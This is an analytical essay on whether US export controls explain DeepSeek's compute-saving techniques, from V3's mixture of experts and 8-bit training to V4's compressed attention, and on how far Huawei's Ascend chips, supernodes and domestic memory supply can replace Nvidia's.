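In 1932 the economist John Hicks proposed that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. A region short of farm workers should develop better harvesting machines, and a laboratory short of chips should write software that needs fewer of them.

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million on compute to train a model. A new method that halves the compute needed would save it $5 million. If controls double the price of compute and the laboratory still wants to train the same model, the method would save $10 million, so the laboratory can justify spending twice as much on inventing it.

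However, an American laboratory that spends $100 million on training would save $50 million with the same method. A method costs the same to invent however many chips later use it, so the laboratories that use the most compute have a strong reason to use it more efficiently, even when chips are easy to buy. Scarcity should matter most for methods that only a laboratory with restricted access to chips needs.

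### How DeepSeek-V3 saves compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Like other language models, it splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Each token passes through 61 layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which contains most of the parameters.

A conventional "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. V3 is a mixture of experts. In all but its first three layers, the feed-forward part consists of 257 smaller networks, called experts. One expert processes every token. The model scores each of the other 256 on how well it suits the token, runs only the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion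 for each token.

According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, training V3 takes about 250 billion calculations per token. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with fewer total parameters, takes 2,448 billion.

The saving disappears if most tokens go to the same few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier designs penalized uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. Instead, DeepSeek adds a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The adjustment affects only which experts run, not how much their outputs count.

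V3's second large saving is in memory. A model calculates two lists of numbers from each token for attention, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it compares a third list, the query, with all the earlier keys and gives more weight to the values whose keys match best. Models store the old keys and values to avoid recalculating them. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and fills high-bandwidth memory.

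V3 does this 128 times in parallel in each layer, with keys and values of 128 numbers each, so a standard design would store 32,768 numbers per token per layer. V3's latent attention instead stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, from which the model can rebuild the keys and values, plus 64 that record the token's position. At two bytes per number, 576 numbers in each of 61 layers take 70 kilobytes per token. Zhao and colleagues give 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B. A 100,000-token conversation therefore needs about 7 gigabytes of memory with V3 and 52 with Llama.

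DeepSeek also trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed of calculation. But an 8-bit number has at most 256 values, so rounding errors can ruin training. Engineers usually rescale a whole table of numbers to fit the available range, but one very large number can then push the small ones to zero. DeepSeek rescales small groups separately, such as each set of 128 numbers passing through a layer, so a very large number affects only its own group.

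Nvidia's chips also lose precision when they add up 8-bit products. In one of DeepSeek's tests, this caused errors of up to nearly 2 percent. V3's software therefore moves the running total into a 32-bit format after every 128 products, and it keeps the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error differed from that of 16-bit training by less than 0.25 percent.

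V3 also learns to predict the token after next. This lets it generate two tokens at once and then check the second, which Zhao and colleagues found to be correct 80 to 90 percent of the time. As a result, it generates text 1.8 times as fast.

### Hiding the slow links between H800s

A mixture of experts reduces calculation but requires chips to exchange more data. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer of V3 over 64 chips in eight machines, so each token's data had to travel to its experts and back in almost every layer. Without special scheduling, V3 would have spent about as much time moving data as calculating.

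DeepSeek addressed this with a schedule called DualPipe. Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters. DualPipe cuts both into short stages and pairs a forward pass on one batch of text with a backward pass on another. While data for one batch move between chips, the chips calculate for the other. Ten seconds of calculation and ten of communication would then take little more than ten seconds instead of twenty.

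DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to handle communication, leaving 112 for computation, and DualPipe uses extra memory because it keeps two copies of the model's parameters.

DeepSeek also reduced the traffic between machines by restricting each token's eight experts in V3 to at most four machines. The token's data cross the network once for each machine, so at most four times instead of up to eight, and the chips inside each machine pass them on over faster links.

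DeepSeek's third measure was to avoid tensor parallelism, in which several chips share a single multiplication and exchange partial results in every layer. This requires very fast links inside each machine, which the H800 lacks. DeepSeek could train without tensor parallelism because it had saved enough memory elsewhere, for example by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

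In the earlier example, a training step took ten seconds on H100s and 12.5 on H800s. If the chips exchange data while they calculate, and the exchange adds no time, both need only the eight seconds of calculation. Even if the H800 uses 20 of its 132 units for communication, it needs about 9.4 seconds. Good software could therefore remove most of the handicap that the October 2022 rule imposed. The 2023 rule was much harder to work around because the H20's weakness is slow calculation, which software could not make up for in the same way.

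### What V3's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated the cost of V3 by multiplying the time its chips spent on training by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training to follow instructions and answer well | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
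| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours reported for V3 amount to about 57 days of work on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s. The total is plausible, because *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and gets a similar figure, about 2.5 million chip-hours. It concludes that V3's design follows the usual relationship between a model's size and its training compute.

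The total leaves out most of the cost of running a laboratory. DeepSeek excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The total also omits salaries and the cost of building a cluster. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, which had to be trained separately. CSIS cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, based on unnamed industry sources, that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the cost of V3's final run.

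V3 was also less remarkable than comparisons with Llama make it look. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), 11 times as many hours as V3. But Llama needs almost ten times as many calculations per token, and Meta trained it on a similar number of tokens. V3's mixture-of-experts design therefore explains nearly all of the difference, and Meta could have used one too.

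### R1's extra stage of training

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which attracted far more attention than V3. R1 is V3 with an added stage of reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes out its reasoning on problems in subjects such as mathematics, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

DeepSeek's method, GRPO, saves compute here as well. The model answers each question several times, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Training then encourages the correct answers by 0.75 and discourages the others by 0.25, before a correction for how widely the scores vary. A common alternative uses more compute because it trains a second large model just to estimate the average.

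Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that R1 was much less interesting than V3 as engineering. He wrote that R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's o1 and was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed. The kind of reinforcement learning used to train R1 was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. R1's success is poor evidence that a laboratory can compete without much compute, because no company had yet spent much on this stage of training.

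### V4's compressed attention

DeepSeek's next large redesign, V4, came out in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. The redesign is mainly meant to reduce the computation needed to process very long texts. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. This growth matters for AI agents, which may process large collections of documents or code.

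*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of compressed attention, which V4 alternates between. The first merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries, four tokens at a time according to Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. A million-token text therefore becomes 250,000 entries. A small, fast calculation scores these entries for relevance, and full attention runs only on those with the highest scores. The second kind merges many more tokens into each entry, leaving few enough for attention to run on all of them. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

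With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per new token as the previous model, V3.2, and 10 percent as much cache, even though it uses more parameters per token.

V4 stores its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. This halves the memory that the experts need compared with 8-bit storage. DeepSeek rounds the parameters during the later stages of training so that the model adapts to the lower precision. The 4-bit format does not yet speed up the main calculations on the chips DeepSeek uses. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, at about twice the speed of older chips, while DeepSeek has had to use the older ones. American laboratories can therefore gain more from 4-bit numbers than DeepSeek can.

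DeepSeek also improved its method for hiding communication delays. V4 divides the experts into small groups and starts calculating for one group while data for the next are still arriving. In general use, this made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek calculates that one gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion calculations per second, and advises chip designers not to make links faster than that.

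A smaller model followed in September 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about an eightieth of V3's. The smaller model saves this space by sharing one cache among several layers and storing the entries as 4-bit numbers. It also uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing, which suits agents because they read far more than they write.

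DeepSeek reports that the untuned version of V4.1-Flash performs about as well as the untuned V4-Pro, with a third of the parameters. Artificial Analysis tested the finished model and got less favorable results. DeepSeek acknowledges that the model trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

### Which techniques answer the controls?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that "scarcity fosters innovation." In its account, American engineers have so much compute that they feel little pressure to use it well, while Chinese engineers know that they cannot succeed just by adding chips. The controls may therefore have sped up Chinese progress.

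Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot, said in 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", which forced it to focus on research and efficiency (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). But a start-up can lack compute because it lacks money, not only because of export controls. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, and two months later it released Kimi K3, which has 2.7 trillion parameters and is much larger than its earlier models.

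DeepSeek's engineers mention the controls directly. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited them to just over 2,000. They also say they designed their training schedule around the H800's limits. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who sees DeepSeek's use of methods suited to slow links between chips as strong evidence that it did train on H800s.

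Sorting the techniques by what they save gives a weaker result than Brookings suggests.

| Technique | What it saves | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Calculation | Any laboratory |
| Latent and compressed attention | Memory, and calculation on long texts | Any laboratory |
| 8-bit training | Calculation and memory | Any laboratory with suitable chips |
| Predicting two tokens | Time when writing | Any laboratory |
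| DualPipe and the four-machine limit | Time spent waiting for data | Any laboratory that spreads experts over many machines |
| Training without tensor parallelism | Traffic inside each machine | Mainly users of the H800 |
| 4-bit numbers | Memory, and calculation on newer chips | Any laboratory, especially with Blackwell chips |

Only one row in the table clearly describes a response to a limit specific to the H800, the export version of the chip. DualPipe and the four-machine limit deal mostly with the network between machines, which is no slower for the H800 than for the H100. The H100's links inside a machine are more than twice as fast as the H800's, so there would be even more reason to keep traffic off the network on H100s. The H100 also has the imprecise 8-bit addition that DeepSeek had to work around.

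Companies that faced no chip controls were also working on these techniques before V3. DeepSeek's report on V3 credits earlier work on mixtures of experts, including Google papers from 2017 and 2021. DeepSeek's own contribution was to use many more, smaller experts and to balance the load among them better. The French start-up Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, and Google, which had ample computing power, used the same approach for Gemini 1.5 in February 2024. Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training before V3, though Zhao and colleagues know of no earlier large open model that used it.

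DeepSeek's efficiency may also come from its parent company, High-Flyer, a hedge fund that has practised high-frequency trading, in which being a few billionths of a second faster can decide who makes the profit. CSIS notes that such firms work hard to make their computers faster, and that American AI laboratories recruit from them for this reason. High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s by mid-2022, before the first chip rule. DeepSeek would probably have been good at efficient engineering even without a chip shortage.

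The controls are therefore a good explanation for some of DeepSeek's choices, such as training without tensor parallelism. They may also have led the company to push common methods further and sooner than it otherwise would have. They do not explain why it wanted to save compute.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei argued that V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected by late 2024. He estimated that new methods cut the cost of training a model of a given quality by a factor of about four each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months before his essay, for a few tens of millions of dollars, so an equally good model should have become three to four times cheaper to train. V3 was somewhat weaker, which he thought accounted for another factor of two. A model like V3 could therefore cost about an eighth as much as the older American models and still be on trend.

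Whether V3 looks exceptional depends on the estimated rate of efficiency gains. Amodei called his factor of four a year a guess, and in 2020 his team had published an estimate of only 1.68. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimate of three. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's final run cost about a fifth as much. Over nine to 12 months, and with Amodei's allowance for quality, a rate of four predicts that V3 would cost a sixth to an eighth as much as Sonnet, and a rate of three predicts a fifth to a sixth. V3 is close to the trend in both cases. Only the old rate of 1.68, which predicts about a third, would make V3 look exceptional.

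Amodei competes with DeepSeek and wanted stricter controls, so his essay's conclusion suited his interests. But CSIS also considers V3's efficiency a continuation of existing trends, and was surprised mainly that a Chinese laboratory had achieved it.

A trend can't show why a particular company found the savings. If scarcity pushed DeepSeek to find in 2024 what others would have found in 2025, the industry's costs would still follow a smooth curve. Amodei also argues against the scarcity explanation on the grounds that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. The reported 50,000 chips would put it within a factor of two or three of them. That argument depends on the chip count, which Amodei acknowledged might be wrong. It also fits poorly with DeepSeek's statement that it could connect only about 2,000 chips in one network.

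### Why efficiency does not close the compute gap

A laboratory's results depend on how much compute it has multiplied by how efficiently it uses that compute. Suppose the leader has 5 units and the laggard has 1. If the laggard invents a method that triples what each unit can do, it has the equivalent of 3 units against the leader's 5. When the leader adopts the method, it has the equivalent of 15. The leader again has five times as much as the laggard, and the absolute gap has grown from 4 units to 12.

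The laggard therefore keeps its gain only until the leader copies the method, which does not take long when the laggard publishes it. CSIS reports that Western researchers soon reproduced some of DeepSeek's results and that American companies began to adapt its techniques. Some of those companies had already discovered a few of the techniques but had not published them, so DeepSeek gives its rivals more information than it gets back.

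Methods that compensate for a restricted chip can narrow the gap permanently, because the leader has no use for them. But they can only remove the handicap they were designed for. In the H800 example, that handicap made each training step take a quarter longer, which is very little beside a fivefold difference in compute.

More compute also helps a laboratory discover new methods. Zhao and colleagues explain that testing every technique on a full-size model would have been too expensive, so DeepSeek tested them on small models, made minimal adjustments at a larger scale and then combined them in a single training run. A laboratory with more chips can run more large tests and find out sooner which ideas still work at full size.

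Laboratories also don't usually respond to savings by using less compute. Amodei argues that they put all of the savings into better models, because better models are so valuable. DeepSeek has done the same. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. V4-Pro had 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so it took about three times as much compute as V3 had 16 months earlier. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the industry's compute grows 4.6-fold a year, which would be almost eightfold over the same period. DeepSeek's largest training runs have therefore probably grown much more slowly than those of the leaders.

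Efficiency helps a country that is behind reach any fixed level of ability sooner. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from DeepSeek's V3 that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop progress. This is a problem for a policy meant to deny China a particular military or hacking capability, even if American models stay ahead.

### What DeepSeek could not do

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had received less training compute. DeepSeek planned to fix this with more compute rather than a cleverer design. V3.2 also needed longer answers to match the quality of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the extra length offset some of the savings on each token.

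V4 had more training, but DeepSeek was then short of chips to run it for users. V4-Pro launched at $3.48 per million tokens of output, compared with $30 for OpenAI's model and $25 for Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). But it cost about 12 times as much as the smaller V4-Flash. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* reports that DeepSeek blamed the difference on its chip shortage and expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's new chips arrived in large numbers later in the year.

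In May, DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount on V4-Pro permanent, cutting the price of output to 6 yuan per million tokens. In August it raised the price to 27 yuan during working hours and half that at other times, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026). The working-hours price was higher than the 24 yuan it had charged at launch. Part of the rise may reflect a better model, since DeepSeek released the finished version of V4-Pro at the same time. But charging double at busy times is a common way to ration something scarce, which suggests that DeepSeek had too few chips to meet demand even for a very efficient model.

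## How far can Huawei's Ascend chips replace Nvidia's?

Huawei's Ascend chips can already do much of the work of running trained models, but DeepSeek, which has tried to train models on them, still trains mainly on Nvidia chips. Huawei plans a new generation every year, and in September 2026 it brought the release of its next chip forward by nine months. Ascend is therefore the clearest way China could step up its response to the controls. But Huawei cannot make enough chips for its Chinese customers, and many of those it made in 2025 contained processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

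In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that Huawei was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies. Their goal, according to CSIS, was for China to meet more than 70 percent of its own needs across the whole chip industry by 2028. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said the export controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain. Huawei's AI chip programme predates the controls, since the company released the main software for those chips in 2018, but the controls gave it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

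### From the 910B to the 980

The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, combines two processors like the one in the older 910B. In 2026 Huawei began to replace it with the 950, which comes in two versions. The 950PR has slow, cheap memory. Huawei designed it for reading a user's request, which takes a lot of calculation but little memory traffic. The 950DT has memory two and a half times as fast as the 950PR's. It is for training and for writing answers, when the chip has to reread the model's parameters and its KV cache for every new token.

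The performance figures below are in Epoch AI's H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Launch | Performance (H100 = 1) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | about 2023 | about 0.4 | 64 | about 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 0.8 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 0.5 | 96 or 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 (planned) | 1 | 288 | 9.6 |

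Whether the 950 is a step backwards from the 910C depends on the kind of arithmetic. The 910C has no built-in support for the 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses, so it does those calculations with 16-bit numbers, at just under 800 trillion a second. The 950 does 1,000 trillion a second with 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion with 4-bit ones. It may well be the faster chip for a model like DeepSeek's V4, which stores most of its parameters as 4-bit numbers.

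Huawei had planned to launch the 960 at the end of 2027. At its annual conference in September 2026, it split the 960 into two versions and moved both launches earlier, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为全联接大会* (2026). The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The 970 and 980 should follow in 2028 and 2029, each doubling computing speed again. If Huawei keeps to this schedule, the 970 will roughly match Nvidia's B200, which came out four years earlier.

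An earlier launch will not necessarily give China more compute. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026) puts the 960DT's memory at 288 gigabytes. That is three times as much memory as the smaller 950DT has, but the 960DT is only twice as fast. If memory limits production, each gigabyte that Huawei moves from the smaller 950DT to the 960DT will support a third less computation. The 960DT would still be useful, because customers would need fewer chips and fewer connections between them.

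### Joining thousands of weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It calls the result a supernode, a group of chips connected by links so fast that the group works almost like one machine. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack. Huawei planned to ship a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the end of 2026. It has 8,192 chips in 128 racks and covers 1,000 square metres, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*.

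One of Nvidia's racks with 72 B300 chips does 972,000 trillion 4-bit calculations a second. A full Huawei SuperPoD does about 16.4 million trillion, so matching it would take 17 Nvidia racks. The table compares the two, using Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for a B300 and Huawei's September price for a 950DT.

| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 17 Nvidia racks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,192 | 1,224 |
| Racks | 128 | 17 |
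| 4-bit calculations per second | 16.4 million trillion | 16.5 million trillion |
| Combined memory speed (terabytes per second) | 32,800 | 9,800 |
| Price of the chips | over $305 million | about $49 million |

Huawei needs almost seven times as many chips as Nvidia for the same amount of calculation, and they cost about six times as much in total. Huawei's price covers a card with some other components, so the real gap is probably a little smaller. Comparing the chips on 4-bit calculations also favours Nvidia, whose lead is smaller in the 8-bit calculations common in training. But the SuperPoD can read from memory more than three times as fast as the Nvidia racks combined, which is useful when a model is generating answers for many users.

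The network is harder to compare. Inside Nvidia's rack, every chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to any other, even when all are sending at once. Between racks, the speed drops to 100 gigabytes a second. Each chip in Huawei's SuperPoD can send 1,000 gigabytes a second into the network, but data for a distant chip has to pass through several layers of shared links, which may be congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how much this congestion slows the SuperPoD.

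For mixture-of-experts models, the network may be good enough. Based on DeepSeek's calculation of the link speed V4 needs, an Ascend 950 doing 1,000 trillion calculations per second would need about 164 gigabytes per second, a sixth of what it can send. The links could therefore lose most of their speed to congestion without delaying the calculations. Software would still have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

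All these connections use power. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 559 kilowatts, and a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips about 145. The Huawei system does about 1.7 times as much calculation, so it uses about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. At half a yuan per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about 2.4 million yuan a year, roughly the price of ten 950DTs. The high power use is inconvenient, but the chips cost much more than the electricity.

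Huawei is reducing the power its networks need. Its planned 960 supernode uses 5,500 new optical units, which turn electrical signals into light close to the chip, instead of 48,000 conventional modules. Huawei says this saves 550 kilowatts and doubles the time the system runs between failures. However, 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026) reports that the supernode joins 4,096 chips, not the 15,488 Huawei had planned, and that experts see this as a sign of chip and memory shortages.

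### Making processors without EUV machines

SMIC makes Huawei's processors with deep-ultraviolet machines, because the export controls keep it from buying extreme-ultraviolet ones. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its next chips. SMIC's next process should be about 20 percent denser. Huawei therefore has to get most of its planned improvements by making processors larger or putting more of them in each package.

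Larger processors are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips, each 137 square millimetres, work. If defects are spread evenly, the share of processors that work is 0.7 to the power of A/137, where A is the processor's area in square millimetres. About 18 percent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre processors would then work, and about 35 percent of the 950's, which measure about 400. A standard wafer, the silicon disc on which factories print chips, would yield about 19 working processors of the larger size or 62 of the smaller, ignoring waste at the edges.

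This is probably why Huawei made the 950's processors smaller. The real yields may be better than calculated, since manufacturers can switch off a damaged part of a chip and sell the rest. But with a poor manufacturing process, Huawei can't make large processors and still get a good number of working ones.

SMIC has little spare capacity. In the third quarter of 2026 it used 97.3 percent of its capacity, up from 93.7 percent in the second, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). That is slightly below the 98 percent Kok and colleagues reported. The figure covers all of SMIC's chips, and the company's largest market is consumer electronics, so it does not show how busy its AI processor lines are. SMIC increased its capacity by only about 2 percent that quarter.

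Huawei has also used processors from TSMC, which could not legally supply it. In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. According to CSIS, TSMC made more than two million processors for Huawei this way. A 910C needs two, so this was enough for about a million 910Cs before losses in assembly.

These processors may account for most of Huawei's recent production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 of the 910B and 610,000 of the 910C from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and that a fifth of the packages failed in assembly. That output would have required about 1.9 million processors. SMIC made some of them, but Huawei could have reached nearly the same output with TSMC's alone. Ascend sales in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how many chips China could make by itself.

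Huawei hopes to get around its lack of EUV lithography by stacking one layer of circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. Huawei reports that partly folding its 2026 phone processor raised the number of transistors per square millimetre by 54 percent. The first folded Ascend chip, the 990, is due in 2030.

Stacking makes the yield problem worse, because both layers have to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of stacked phone chips would work, compared with only about 1 percent of stacks made from two 800-square-millimetre processors. Huawei could test the layers and join only the good ones, though the bonding can fail too. China can still import many of the tools for joining layers, which probably made the method more attractive. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, made with a much denser process than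 Huawei's.

### Where Huawei gets its memory

HBM is scarcer than processors. Before the United States restricted it in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. A 910C uses eight of the 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, and estimates which memory they will use. The last column applies Epoch AI's conversion rates to each group.

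| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory slower than HBM | about 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | about 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | about 40,000 |

Chips with foreign memory would provide about 43 percent of the total compute, and those with Chinese HBM only 14 percent. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain because Epoch AI derives it from unusual rises in the revenue of two memory distributors. But if the stockpile runs out, Huawei will have to replace the 910C's share in 2027 with chips that use Chinese memory, or its output will fall.

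SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase its wafer starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make chips equivalent to about a million H100s in 2028, slightly more than it makes in 2026 with HBM from all sources. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, it could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million. That would still be well below American output, but enough for China to train and run much larger models than it can now.

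Huawei also designs its own memory, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, and describes both as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM. In a picture that appears to show the 950PR, the memory is too far from the processors to be HBM, and HiBL's speed is closer to that of the memory in phones and laptops. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei found a way to make hundreds of thousands of AI chips without HBM, their scarcest part. Using slower memory would also explain why the 950PR is good at only one half of running a model.

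Huawei is due to present a more ambitious memory design at a chip conference in February 2027. すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) reports that it has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as the current industry standard, HBM4, so it could move twice as much data at the same speed per line. Huawei builds it by bonding five whole wafers together before cutting them into chips. However, a design at the conference-paper stage is still a long way from mass production, and it does not give Huawei more factories to make the memory in.

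### Output and prices

The US Commerce Department forecast that Huawei would make 200,000 chips in 2025, a quarter of the 800,000 that Epoch AI now estimates. The forecast may have been closer to what China could make without foreign parts, since Epoch AI's figure includes chips with TSMC processors and Korean memory.

The estimates for 2026 agree more closely. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. That would be almost twice as many as in 2025. Together, the chips would have about as much compute as 880,000 H100s, which is still less than 4 percent of the compute that Nvidia produces.

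Reports disagree about which chips are in the supernodes Huawei has deployed. 华尔街见闻 says Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 supernodes built from the 950, but TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says that these were 910C systems and that the 950 version had only just gone into use. TechNode is probably right. A thousand CloudMatrix systems, which use the 910C, would contain 384,000 chips, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 910C production. The 950 system that Huawei displayed in July had 1,024 chips, so a thousand of those would need more than a million, almost all the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

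In September 2026 Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50 percent higher than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The increase reflects the rising cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much 4-bit calculation per dollar as the 950DT, and the same memory speed per dollar. At the new price, the B300 offers 6.3 times as much calculation per dollar and almost twice the memory speed. Chinese companies cannot legally buy the B300, so they may still find the 950DT worth the money. But in the contest model's terms, the laggard's unit cost has risen, even though it now has a domestic supplier.

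Despite the higher price, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). At 250,000 yuan each, they would cost 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, and provide about as much compute as 80,000 H100s. Сизов (2026), in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, translates a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek wanted even more. Huawei may need over a year to fill the order, because a shortage of parts will limit production of the 950DT to a few hundred thousand in 2026.

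Huawei wants foreign customers too. A 1-billion-yuan cluster that opened in southern China in November serves customers abroad and was the first to use the 950DT, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At the September price, 1 billion yuan would buy at most 4,000 chips. Xu has said that Huawei cannot even meet demand in China, so it is unlikely to compete with Nvidia abroad on a large scale soon.

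### Moving software away from Nvidia

Programmers have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools. An AI model depends on many small programs, called kernels, that tell the chip how to do each kind of calculation. Kernels written for CUDA do not run on Ascend, so a developer who switches has to rewrite them with Huawei's tools, CANN, and then find out why some are slow or give slightly different results.

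A weaker chip with good software could outperform a stronger chip with poor software. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Nvidia currently has the advantage in software, because Huawei's CANN is years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

Huawei has made it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips. Older Ascend chips required a different style of programming, but the 950 also supports the style used in CUDA, though this takes up some space on the chip. In September 2025 Huawei promised to publish the source code of the main components of its CANN software and to give outside developers 1,500 petaflops of computing power and 30,000 development boards a year. That is roughly the computing power of 1,500 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit calculations.

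Chinese developers are helping Huawei's chips replace Nvidia's. DeepSeek wrote many of V4's kernels in TileLang, a language that can produce code for different makes of chip, and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to the model. Within hours of V4's release, Huawei announced that all its supernodes could run it. In an April 2026 Reuters report, Baptista quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, as saying that DeepSeek's models could perform similarly on Huawei and Nvidia hardware.

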